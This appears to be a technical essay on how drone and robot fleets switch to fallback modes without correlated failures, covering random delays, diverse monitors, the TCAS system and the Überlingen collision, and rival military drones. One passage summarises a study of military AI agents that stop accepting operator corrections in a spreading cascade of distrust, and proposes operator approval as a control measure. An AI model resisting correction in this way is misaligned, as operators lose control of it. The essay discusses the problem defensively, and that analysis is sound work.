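Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, use both in a design for robots that normally follow a central planner and coordinate among themselves when central control becomes too demanding or risky. In their simulation, the robots leave the planner only after it has exceeded its time limit for several batches of tasks in a row, and return only after several successful batches. The controller did not chatter under steady, pulsed or oscillating demand. The simulation drew planning times and costs from distributions based on benchmark runs, did not model the robots' motion, and used planner overload as the only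 trigger. It supports the switching rule but provides little evidence about how a fleet behaves while it switches.

A fixed dwell time can also keep a fleet synchronised. Forty drones that fall back in the same second and wait 60 seconds will all be free to return in the same second. If each drone instead picks a random wait between 60 and 180 seconds, they return at an average of one every three seconds. The extra wait uses only battery and mission time, as long as the drones are safe where they are. The German ordinance has a similar effect. Each on-off plant must wait at least 30 seconds and reconnects only when the frequency is back at or below its own threshold, so the plants return in steps.

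Longer waits create another problem for a fleet that normally relies on a central planner. Zhou and Hunt point out that while the robots are on their own, their position estimates drift and their beliefs about who is doing which task diverge. The longer this lasts, the more work it takes to bring the robots back under the planner.

### Random delay

Delaying the fallback itself requires much more safety margin, because the danger gets closer during the delay. A unit closing on an obstacle at 50 metres per second needs 50 metres more margin for each second of delay. If the delay is random, the margin has to cover the longest possible delay, which is twice the average.

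| Longest delay | Extra margin at 50 m/s | Average rate for 40 drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | All 40 at once |
| 2 seconds | 100 metres | 20 a second |
| 10 seconds | 500 metres | 4 a second |
| 1 minute | 3 kilometres | 40 a minute |
| 20 minutes | 60 kilometres | 2 a minute |

A delay of a few seconds could relieve a radio channel that overloads when 40 drones report at once, but not a landing site that takes two drones a minute. Landing all 40 would take about 20 minutes, so the drones would have to start falling back 60 kilometres before they reached the danger.

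The designer can mostly avoid this problem by splitting the fallback into two steps. Each drone immediately does whatever keeps it safe, such as braking to a hover, and the drones stagger only their flights home. The delay then uses up battery instead of distance. This doesn't work for a drone that can't hold its position safely, for example because a battery problem triggered the fallback.

Random delays also leave some switches bunched together. If 40 drones each pick a random moment within ten seconds to switch, the average is four a second, but the busiest second will typically have about seven. Fixed time slots based on each drone's ID number would give exactly four a second without needing a working radio, but they are easier for an opponent to learn.

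### Diverse sensors and software

Using different sensors across a fleet can remove the need for some fallbacks. If half the fleet can navigate by camera, jamming that disables satellite positioning should ground only the other half. Using different monitoring software helps only against mistakes, such as a false alarm that one monitor raises and another does not. Two correct monitors that depend on satellite positioning will both respond to jamming, even if their code is different.

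Writing the switching rules independently helps less than one might expect, because independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this with 27 programs, which students at two American universities wrote separately from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The programs passed an acceptance test of 200 cases and then ran on a million random ones.

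Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst handled more than 99% of the cases correctly. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that even programs with apparently different mistakes could fail on the same inputs.

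Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already given an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. If two teams work with no contact at all, the probability that both their programs fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

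Independence would give only the first term. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each of two monitors raises a false alarm in one scene out of 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would do so in one scene out of a million. Now suppose all the false alarms occur in the hardest 1% of scenes, where each monitor errs 10% of the time. If the errors are independent within those scenes, both monitors err in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all scenes, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times as often as if their errors were fully independent, but a tenth as often as if the same monitor were used everywhere.

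Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Cases that are hard for one method may then be easy for another, so joint failures can in principle be even rarer than if the failures were independent. This is a reason to choose monitors that work on different principles, such as a radar rule and a camera network, rather than give two teams the same specification.

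Learned models have a similar problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match about a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

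These were text models answering questions, so the result applies to a drone's vision network only by analogy. Still, it suggests that networks from two suppliers may not be very independent. A designer can check by testing both in the same smoke, glare and darkness and counting how often they raise false alarms together. This overlap is also a better input to the beta and correlation estimates than the number of suppliers.

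### Verifying a mixed fleet

Each additional monitor needs its own verification, and the designer also has to check how the different types interact. Counting each type with itself, the number of pairings to check rises from one with a single type to ten with four. Each software update to one of the four types means checking four of those pairings again.

Giving units different rules can also break a proof that assumes they share one. In Distributed Simplex, if one drone's baseline controller uses different constraints from the other's, their two halves of the braking may no longer add up to the total required. Different thresholds or delays would also invalidate the guarantee by Lederer and colleagues, which holds only if all units switch together.

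Switching rules can differ somewhat between drones without invalidating the proofs. In the 2020 version of Distributed Simplex, the theorem still holds if a unit falls back earlier than the decision module requires, because it covers the pair whichever controller each unit is using. The designer can therefore vary the additional triggers, such as poor positioning or a weak radio signal, while every drone keeps the same collision test and baseline controller. This does not protect against a bug in the shared test or controller, but those need the most careful verification anyway.

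### Regional limits

A fleet operator can also limit how many units may leave their task in one region at a time. If a search area has 40 drones and the limit is ten, the other 30 must hold until some of the first ten have landed. As with random delay, the limit can apply only to the flight home or other discretionary steps. It must never stop a drone from avoiding a collision or from landing when its battery is nearly empty.

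The fleet still has to keep to the limit when the radio is down. A fixed order loaded before take-off needs no communication, but it can't account for drones that have failed or moved. The order also has to mix the groups within each region. If all ten drones in the first group are searching the same valley, jamming there will still send all ten home together. The German ordinance addressed the same problem by requiring an even spread within each control area as well as across the country.

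Zhou and Hunt propose, but do not test, a related idea in which each region decides separately whether to leave central control. A crowded part of a warehouse could coordinate locally while the rest continued to follow the planner. This limits a fallback to the region that needs it, but it doesn't prevent every region from switching if they all meet their conditions at once.

### When only part of the fleet has switched

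While a mode change spreads through a fleet, some units follow the old rules and others the new ones. Zhou and Hunt call this interval a "window of vulnerability", because neither the planner's guarantees nor the coherence of a self-organised swarm holds. For example, a drone that still follows the planner may expect its neighbour to cross a corridor at the scheduled time, while the neighbour is already navigating by local rules. They describe limiting this interval as an open problem.

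Under one switching rule, the central planner decides when a region should leave central control. This seems reasonable when the planner is overloaded, because it can still send the order. Under sudden jamming, the order may not arrive, so each drone has to decide for itself, and the drones will probably switch at different times.

Staggering the switches cannot reduce both the average switching rate and the time the fleet spends in a mixed state, because the rate multiplied by the time always equals the number of drones that switch. If 40 drones switch over 2 seconds, they load a shared resource with an average of 20 switches a second. Spreading the switches over 20 seconds cuts that to 2 a second but leaves the fleet in a mixed state ten times as long.

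How long the fleet can safely stay mixed depends on what the drones are switching. The Distributed Simplex proof holds however long the interval lasts, but a change of traffic rules may have no such proof. The designer should stagger the steps that are provably safe in a mixed fleet and complete the others as quickly as possible, even if that raises the peak load.

The order of switching can help too. If 40 drones in a line switch one after another in random order, then at the halfway point about 20 of the 39 neighbouring pairs are mixed, meaning only one drone of the pair has switched. If they switch from one end of the line to the other, only one pair is mixed at any time, and the peak load is the same. This favours switching region by region. But each drone needs to know its place in the order, and drones that may lose satellite positioning have to store that place beforehand.

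Zhou and Hunt also worry that identical robots may all start to behave alike after the switch, when there is no longer a central planner to give them different jobs and the group needs variety. Zhou and Hunt propose storing different behaviours in the robots in advance and leaving these inactive while the planner is in charge. In a search fleet, some drones might hold position after losing contact, others might continue their search pattern, and others might fly back to restore the link.

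Each robot would store a baseline behaviour fixed before the mission and an update that the planner keeps revising while it has contact. The update fits the current situation better, so a robot would use it first after losing contact. As the robots move and the update becomes outdated, they would gradually revert to the baseline. This could prevent forty drones from all returning at once after a link failure, but it would also give the designer more combinations to verify. The idea remains a proposal, and Zhou and Hunt have yet to specify how the robots would switch from the update to the baseline or how to keep the group coherent while they do.

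### Human approval before a unit raises its defences

A cascade can also spread through distrust between agents. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this might happen among military AI agents that interpret orders and make their own plans. One compromised agent behaves strangely, so its neighbours raise their defences and become less likely to accept corrections. That makes them look strange to their own neighbours, who react in the same way. The operator can lose control of the group even though each reaction may be reasonable by itself.

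Sahoo proposes that an agent report a neighbour's odd behaviour to an operator instead of raising its own defences. Only the operator, or a coordinating agent with the operator's explicit authorisation, may raise them. This removes the automatic link between one unit's reaction and the next, so R in the cascade model should be close to zero for this kind of cascade. R could still rise if a hurried operator approves every request.

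The evidence is an argument and a worked scenario with assumed numbers, in which an opponent feeds false sensor data to a group of eight surveillance drones. The drones' measure of group coherence stays at its maximum throughout the attack, so the scenario never tests the protection against cascades. It does include a correlated restriction, because the governance system limits all eight drones to reversible actions after one only partly follows a correction.

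The framework also adds a common trigger. Each drone must confirm its state with the operator every 15 minutes, and one that misses a confirmation may take only cautious, reversible actions until contact returns. If jamming blocks the link at the scheduled time, all eight drones will enter this restricted mode together. Different confirmation times would stagger the switches, although a long enough outage would still affect every drone.

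Sahoo recognises that an opponent could exploit such rules by faking the signs of lost control. As a partial defence, he suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. Nobody has tested this combination on a fleet. The approved ranges would have to lie entirely on the safe side of the original thresholds.

Human approval takes time, and operators may have little to spare during a mass fallback, when the requests arrive together. If one drone behaves strangely in front of ten neighbours, the operator gets ten reports of one event, so the system should merge them. Under jamming, almost every drone may look strange to the others. Approval therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as refusing a neighbour's data for the rest of a mission. A drone that sees another about to hit it has to move immediately, whatever it suspects about the reason.

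## Coordinating two safety systems that share a protocol

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airlines use, is a well-documented case of independently owned safety layers that engineers designed to interact. Two airliners on a collision course usually belong to different companies, and different manufacturers may have built their avoidance equipment, but the planes have to move in different directions within half a minute. The full version of the system, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend.

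The United States made the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) compulsory on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that the risk of a mid-air collision for jet transports has fallen nearly a hundredfold since 1970, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Better air traffic control and training also contributed to the decline. Unlike the safety layers described so far, TCAS only monitors and advises, so the pilots have to fly the recovery.

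### How TCAS II chooses a direction

Every large aircraft carries a transponder, a radio that answers interrogations with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS interrogates nearby transponders up to once a second and uses the time each reply takes to calculate the distance. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the estimated time to closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic alert to warn the crew when that time falls to 48 seconds, and a resolution advisory with instructions for avoiding the other aircraft when it falls to 35 seconds. Both also require the two aircraft to be close in altitude or about to be.

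To choose a direction, the system projects a standard climb and a standard descent. As Katz and colleagues explain, the projection assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates steadily. The system normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at closest approach, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude when possible. It then picks the weakest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation.

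Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude. In the standard response, an aircraft accelerates vertically at a quarter of g until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute, which moves it about 710 feet up or down in 35 seconds. TCAS aims for 600 feet of vertical separation at cruising altitude, so one aircraft could resolve the conflict alone if the other stayed level. If they move in opposite directions, they pass about 1,420 feet apart, but if both climb, they gain no separation.

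The aircraft therefore have to coordinate. The first to classify the other as a threat chooses whether to climb or descend and sends the other a restriction over the transponder link, repeating it every second while the advisory lasts. If the first aircraft has chosen to climb, it restricts the second to descending, but the second chooses how steeply.

Sometimes both aircraft choose the same direction at the same moment. The one with the higher transponder address, a unique number, then reverses its choice. Like the fixed altitude corridors for returning drones, this rule uses an ID number instead of negotiation.

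The messages coordinate pairs of aircraft. An aircraft caught between two others may receive a combined instruction not to climb or descend, and TCAS may not achieve full separation from both. The middle drone in a line of three has the same problem.

TCAS's designers planned for many units to share one radio channel. Each unit counts the others within about 30 nautical miles and reduces the rate and power of its interrogations as their number grows. The aim is to keep TCAS activity from occupying any transponder more than 2% of the time.

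### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had working TCAS II equipment. The German BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs the events from the flight recorders.

The aircraft were flying at right angles to each other at 36,000 feet, under Zurich's control. One controller was handling two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had put his radar display into a fallback mode that lacked the visual conflict warning and had disconnected the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried eleven times to call him, but could not get through.

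| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS: descend. The crew start down two seconds later | TCAS: climb. The crew push the nose down in the same second |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS: increase descent | |
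| 13 | Crew report a TCAS descent, which the controller does not hear | |
| 8 | | TCAS: increase climb |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot in a spare seat pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. If the Boeing had stayed level and the Tupolev had descended as it did, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. Either the controller's instruction or TCAS would have prevented the collision on its own, but together they led both crews to descend.

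The rules did not make clear whether the crew should obey the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual listed air traffic control instructions among the most important tools for avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an additional instrument. International procedures let pilots use their best judgement. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules as a systemic cause, and concluded that crews must follow a TCAS advisory without delay.

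In contract terms, TCAS guarantees separation on the assumption that neither aircraft manoeuvres against its advisory, and nobody had ensured that this assumption held. The controller could not check it because the automatic link that would have shown him the advisories was not active. If a drone executes its own avoidance manoeuvre, no pilot decides whether to follow the advisory, but a remote operator or a landing routine could still send a conflicting command. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the manoeuvre or the command has priority.

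### Why TCAS did not reverse

TCAS II version 7, which both aircraft carried, can reverse an advisory when the other aircraft does the opposite of what it should. It could have told the Boeing to climb. But the BFU lists several conditions for a reversal:

- At least nine seconds have passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remain before the predicted collision.
- The new direction promises more separation than the old one, and more than 100 feet.
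- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at nearly the same altitude, so the conditions for a reversal were never met. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, describes the flaw as a failure to reverse advisories when two converging aircraft stay within 100 feet of each other in altitude. It lists the flaw as a contributing factor both at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan.

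The conditions were there to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. They work like the hysteresis and dwell times that stop a drone from switching rapidly back and forth between controllers. At Überlingen, the conditions blocked a reversal that the Boeing needed. A designer who adds such a rule should therefore also test it against a neighbour that keeps doing the wrong thing.

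Researchers knew about problems with reversals before the accident. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) describes a first estimate, from mid-2000, of one reversal every two months in French airspace. By mid-2002, researchers estimated that an aircraft would receive a late reversal while the other aircraft manoeuvred against its advisory 4.7 times per million flight hours. This estimate rests on few recorded events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 17. Engineers had also developed a correction. When EUROCONTROL simulated the accident with the corrected system, TCAS issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed it.

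FlightGlobal reported that a later analysis found eight other events of this type in Europe over five years. *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) gives a risk of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour for aircraft with version 7.0, or one collision every three years in European airspace. That is more than 25 times the tolerable rate for equipment hazards. The figure also includes the risk from a second flaw, in which pilots misunderstood the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" and sped up their climb or descent when they should have slowed it.

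### Testing version 7.1

Version 7.1 addresses both flaws. It detects a "vertical chase", in which two aircraft close in altitude are both climbing or both descending, and can reverse the complying aircraft's advisory. It also replaces the ambiguous instruction with "level off, level off".

*Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) reports a stress test of the new version at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The US aviation regulator's technical centre simulated about 8.4 million encounters between two aircraft. It chose speeds and accelerations somewhat beyond what is typical in US airspace and timed the manoeuvres to be as difficult as possible for TCAS. An encounter counted as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart vertically at closest approach. The laboratory then looked for encounters in which the old and new versions had different outcomes.

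| Type of encounter | Near-collisions removed by 7.1 | Near-collisions added by 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft equipped, one pilot ignores the advisory | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft equipped | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft equipped, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows the downside of the correction. Most of those 23 encounters involved an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when TCAS instructed it to do the opposite. Such an aircraft needs time to change vertical direction, and the tracking lags behind it, so for a while it appears to be disobeying, and the new logic orders an unnecessary reversal. In 21 of the 23 cases, the aircraft would not have come so close without TCAS. Chludzinski did not consider this alarming, because the cases combined extreme vertical speeds with an uncommon mix of equipment.

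The clearer spoken instruction, "Level off", also helps the other aircraft tell sooner whether a pilot is complying, perhaps unintentionally, because it often requires a larger change in vertical speed than the old instruction did. In most of the near-collisions that the new instruction prevented when one pilot ignored the advisory, TCAS detected the disobedience sooner and could reverse its advisories in time, or reverse them where it previously had not. Fleet designers can apply the same idea by choosing recovery manoeuvres that neighbouring vehicles can easily recognise.

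These counts are good evidence that the correction works where the old version was weak and that, in these tests, it removes more failures than it introduces. Because the encounters were deliberately extreme, the counts cannot be converted into a risk per flight hour or compared with the collision rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ for version 7.0.

### Replacing the rules with an optimised table

The new near-collisions illustrate a general problem with changing TCAS, whose logic is a large collection of if-then rules. Katz and colleagues point out that any change can affect the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict. During the tests of version 7.1, one proposed change to the reversal logic made matters worse when both pilots complied, and its designers withdrew it.

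ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, instead looks up its advisories in flight from a table computed in advance. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer uses dynamic programming to work out the best advisory for each situation. The computation starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. At each earlier moment, it compares how bad the outcome would be on average after each possible advisory, assuming that the system issues the best advisory at every later moment.

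Suppose, with illustrative numbers throughout, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and one point for an advisory, since needless advisories disturb pilots. If an advisory now would leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, its expected penalty is 1.1 points. If the system waits a second, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will turn out to be harmless and a 10% chance that the system will need to issue an advisory that leaves a 2 in 10,000 chance of collision. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 × (1 + 0.2), or 0.12 points, so the system waits. Later, an advisory might leave a 3 in 10,000 chance of collision, but waiting another second would raise that to 2% if the threat is real. If the chance of a real threat is still 10%, the expected penalty is 1.3 points for an advisory now and 0.1 × (1 + 20), or 2.1 points, for waiting, so the system issues the advisory.

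Such a calculation can treat the other aircraft's future motion as uncertain, rather than assume that it will comply, and can consult the table again whenever new measurements arrive. If a neighbour that should be descending climbs instead, the penalty for continuing to climb rises until a reversal has the lower penalty. The designers don't need to have anticipated a vertical chase, as long as their model gives such behaviour a realistic probability. ACAS X also accounts for measurement errors by using a set of weighted possibilities for the other aircraft's position and speed, whereas TCAS uses a single best estimate.

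Two aircraft that use the same optimised table still need coordination messages, because the table gives both the same output when they meet in a perfectly symmetrical situation.

### Searching for rare joint failures

Engineers use encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft meet in a particular airspace, to estimate how often a collision avoidance system will fail in service. They draw many random encounters from the model and simulate each with and without the system. Katz and colleagues report that, by such estimates, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about eight when only one of the two aircraft has it.

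Random sampling finds rare failures slowly. If a fault causes a near-collision in one encounter in a million, engineers need about three million simulations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A stress test like Chludzinski's finds failures faster but doesn't show which of them are likely. For example, an aircraft can in principle always swerve into another at the last second, and no avoidance system could prevent that.

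Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most probable path to a failure. At each time step, the simulator has some random disturbance x, which might be sensor noise or a manoeuvre by another vehicle. Its probability density in the current state s is p(x | s). The search looks for a sequence of disturbances that ends in a near mid-air collision and maximises

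log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + …

The sum is the log density of the whole path. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries different sequences and concentrates on those that look promising.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to ACAS X prototypes during development. They searched for failures with two aircraft and with three, and reported the results to the developers. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel to find encounters in which only ACAS X failed. Chludzinski's last row contains failures of this kind, in which a new version performs worse than the old one.

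The search can also work when the simulator's internal state is hidden, because it only needs to control the random number generator. Two companies could therefore test their safety layers against each other without sharing code. But the search can't prove that no failures exist, and its ranking is only as good as the disturbance model. Suppose 10% of crews would obey a controller over TCAS. If the simulator makes this choice again every second, the probability that a crew obeys the controller for 30 seconds is 10⁻³⁰, and the search will treat a case like Überlingen as virtually impossible. The probability is 10% if the simulator makes the choice once and keeps it.

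### What made coordination possible

The protocol only requires the two aircraft to exchange a restriction on direction and agree on which has the higher address. They can use different software, and an aircraft with the lower address and version 7 can even send a reversal to a partner with an older version. Compatibility still took deliberate work because, as the BFU notes, the American TCAS and the international standard developed in parallel and were incompatible until version 7.

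Finding the reversal flaw required data from many operators. At 4.7 events per million flight hours, an airline that flies 100,000 hours a year would see about one every two years, hardly enough to reveal a pattern. Correcting the flaw also depended on shared testing, for which the American regulator's technical centre gave Lincoln Laboratory its simulated encounters and copies of its simulation software.

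Regulators made TCAS II compulsory, which matters because each aircraft's system works better when the other aircraft has one too. They were slower to require the corrected version, 7.1. EUROCONTROL's *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (2008) urged airlines to adopt it as soon as possible because the collision risk would persist during the transition. The European Union ordered the upgrade in 2011, eleven years after the first estimate of the problem. Two drone operators who share a protocol might face a similar delay, which a single operator avoids if it can update its whole fleet overnight.

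Airline crews also share an interest in avoiding a collision, so neither aircraft gains by lying and each can accept the other's restriction at face value. Even with a common message format, an opponent could abuse these rules. It could claim the lower address in every encounter, so that the other aircraft always had to give way, or send restrictions that forced the other aircraft towards the ground.

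## Analysing two opposing safety systems that share no protocol

When patrol drones from two rival navies meet, neither side receives anything like the TCAS message that restricts one aircraft's manoeuvres because the other is climbing, and neither would have much reason to believe one. An analyst for side A therefore has to make assumptions about side B's drones, and the consequences of a mistake depend on which assumption is wrong.

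| What A doesn't know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether B has a safety layer | A expects B's drone to turn away, but nothing on board would make it do so |
| What triggers it | A passes at what it considers a normal distance and sets off B's fallback |
| Which manoeuvre it makes | Both drones dodge to the same side |
| How long it takes to react | A sees no reaction, changes course, and meets B's delayed manoeuvre |

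The first row is the hardest to settle by observation, because a safety layer's limits can change with the drone's orders. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette et al., 2026) simulates two teams of robots, each directed by a language model that assigns roles. When a defending robot has orders to capture an attacker, a control barrier function enforces a minimum distance between them. If the order changes to "neutralize", the filter drops that constraint and the robot may ram the attacker. A could watch such robots keep their distance for months without learning what they would do under other orders.

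A safety layer can also work as designed without protecting the other side. In *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the hard constraints only stop the pursuers from hitting each other. Each pursuer has another barrier function for the evader it is chasing, but it is a soft constraint meant to keep the evader within sensing range.

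### Circular contracts

Suppose A's engineers guarantee that A's drones will keep their distance as long as B's do, and B's engineers guarantee the reverse. Each drone is then safe only if the other side's drones keep their distance, which that side never agreed to do.

In the contracts that Phan and colleagues combine, one component's guarantee is unconditional, so the other component can rely on it. Here both guarantees are conditional. Drone A guarantees that it will keep its distance if drone B does, and B guarantees the same if A does. If neither keeps its distance and they collide, both guarantees are still technically satisfied, because neither condition was met.

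Mehmood and colleagues avoid this circle in Distributed Simplex by making each unit's guarantee depend on the pair's current state, not on what the other unit does. But their induction works only because every unit runs the same scheme. A can prove that its own drones do their half of the braking, but however thoroughly it verifies its own software, it still has to assume that B's drones do theirs.

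Opponents could in principle use the same induction, even with different software, if each promised to do its part whenever the pair was recoverable. They would have to agree on which states count as recoverable and how to divide the braking, and each would need a reason to believe the other's promise. Self-interest may not provide that reason, because the two are in what game theorists call a game of chicken. If A is sure that B will brake hard enough for both, A can hold its course and continue its mission, and B can reason the same way about A.

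### The cost of assuming the worst

A can avoid relying on B's promise by planning for a B that doesn't help. Suppose two drones are closing at speed v, A can brake at a, and B accelerates towards A at b. Before the drones stop closing, the gap shrinks by

v² / (2(a − b))

If B brakes as hard as A, then b = −a and the gap shrinks by v²/(4a). If B coasts, it shrinks by v²/(2a), so A needs twice the distance. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses the same condition, in which only one side brakes, for stationary obstacles.

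The table applies the formula to the earlier two-drone example, with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, braking of 5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 2 metres.

| What B does | Starting gap A needs |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s² | 3.25 metres |
| Coasts | 4.5 metres |
| Accelerates towards A at 2.5 m/s² | 7 metres |
| Accelerates towards A at 4 m/s² | 14.5 metres |
| Accelerates towards A at 5 m/s² | No gap is enough |

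In the last row, A can only match B's acceleration, so the closing speed never falls. Real drones have top speeds, and if A is at least as fast as B, some finite starting gap will keep them apart. But if B is faster and keeps closing, no starting distance guarantees separation. With A fleeing at 25 metres per second and B following at 30, a lead of 10 kilometres lasts 33 minutes. A slower drone that turns more tightly might dodge, but its safety then depends on its turning ability as well as distance.

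A drone that needs 14.5 metres will also react to a pass at 10 metres, which would be harmless if B braked. If B plans the same way, the pass triggers both sides' safety layers, although neither side intended harm.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A can regain a guarantee by assuming a limit on what B can do. In *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), each uncrewed surface vessel assumes that every other vessel will use the worst possible control input, so the method can cover groups where some vessels don't cooperate. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) gives a safety theorem for aircraft trying to make progress while pursuers chase them. *Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (2021) presents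 a framework for keeping normal units safe among hostile ones.

These guarantees are proven, but "worst" must mean the worst input within some limit on the opponent, as the last row of the table shows. The designer has to choose that limit.

Suppose A assumes that B can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². By the formula, A needs a starting gap of about 6.2 metres. If B instead accelerates at 4 m/s², the drones will still be closing at about 4.1 metres per second when they reach the 2-metre limit. Their closing speed was 5 metres per second at the start, so a modest error in the assumption has removed nearly all of A's protection.

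A limit on B's endurance can let A escape even when B is faster. If B gains 5 metres per second on A but can chase for only ten minutes, a lead of just over 3 kilometres is enough. If B's battery lasts twelve minutes instead, B will catch A with almost two minutes of battery left.

Physical limits such as these are usually safer assumptions than intentions, because B would need new hardware to exceed them. Assuming that B won't ram allows much smaller gaps, but B can make that assumption false by changing an order. The analyst should therefore calculate whether breaking each assumption leads to a near miss or a collision, as in the two examples.

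### When reactions feed each other

A single encounter can lead to a series of reactions. Suppose A's drones move closer to B's, B's move closer in response, and A's respond to that. Each side's gain is how much it reacts to one unit of action by the other. The loop gain is A's gain multiplied by B's, which gives the size of A's second action relative to its first.

| A's gain | B's gain | Loop gain | A's reaction after ten exchanges |
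|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 4% of the original move |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.91 | 39% of the original move |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.43 | 36 times the original move |

In the last case, A moves 1.3 metres for each metre B moves, and B moves 1.1 metres for each metre A moves. Neither system would look reckless on its own, but each exchange multiplies the reaction by 1.43 (1.3 × 1.1), so after ten exchanges it is about 36 times as large.

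The second row shows that one side can stabilise the loop without the other's cooperation. If A lowers its gain to 0.5, reactions die out as long as B's gain is below 2. A doesn't know B's gain, so it should set its own low enough that reactions die out even if B's is large.

The speed of this loop depends on how long each side takes to respond. Ten exchanges last 40 seconds if each response takes two seconds, long enough that an operator might notice, but only two seconds if each response takes a tenth of a second.

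Delay can also make a stable loop unstable when both sides correct continuously. Suppose A and B both want a 100-metre gap, and each corrects 60% of the error every second. Together they correct 120%, so a gap that is 10 metres too large becomes 2 metres too small a second later and 0.4 metres too large a second after that. If both act on measurements that are one second old, the gap instead swings to 14 metres too small, then 19 too large, then more than 25 too small. With the same delay, either side alone would settle at 100 metres. Each navy could therefore test its drones against a target that flies straight, find nothing wrong, and still get growing swings when the two systems meet.

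Thresholds stop small disturbances from growing. If B ignores any move shorter than 5 metres, it doesn't respond to a 4-metre move by A, even when the loop gain is 1.43. It responds to a 6-metre move with a move of 6.6 metres, and the moves then start to grow. A test that uses only moves below the threshold would miss this growth.

Saturation eventually stops the growth because vehicles have limited speed and space. If neither side can move more than 200 metres at a time, a loop that starts with a 10-metre move and has a gain of 1.43 will reach that limit in the ninth exchange. But both sides then keep reacting at full strength.

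### How hysteresis can produce a repeating cycle

Hysteresis prevents a single vehicle from chattering between modes, but it can produce a slower cycle between two vehicles. For example, A's drone retreats at 10 metres per second when another vehicle comes within 100 metres, and stops retreating when the gap reaches 150 metres. B's drone, which has no hysteresis, tries to observe A's drone from 80 metres away and flies at up to 5 metres per second.

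B approaches, and A retreats when the gap reaches 100 metres. The gap then grows by 5 metres per second and reaches 150 metres after ten seconds, when A stops. B keeps approaching, and the gap is back to 100 metres ten seconds later. This cycle repeats every 20 seconds and moves A's drone 100 metres further from its post each time. After ten minutes the drone has moved 3 kilometres, although B has acted only to keep its observing distance.

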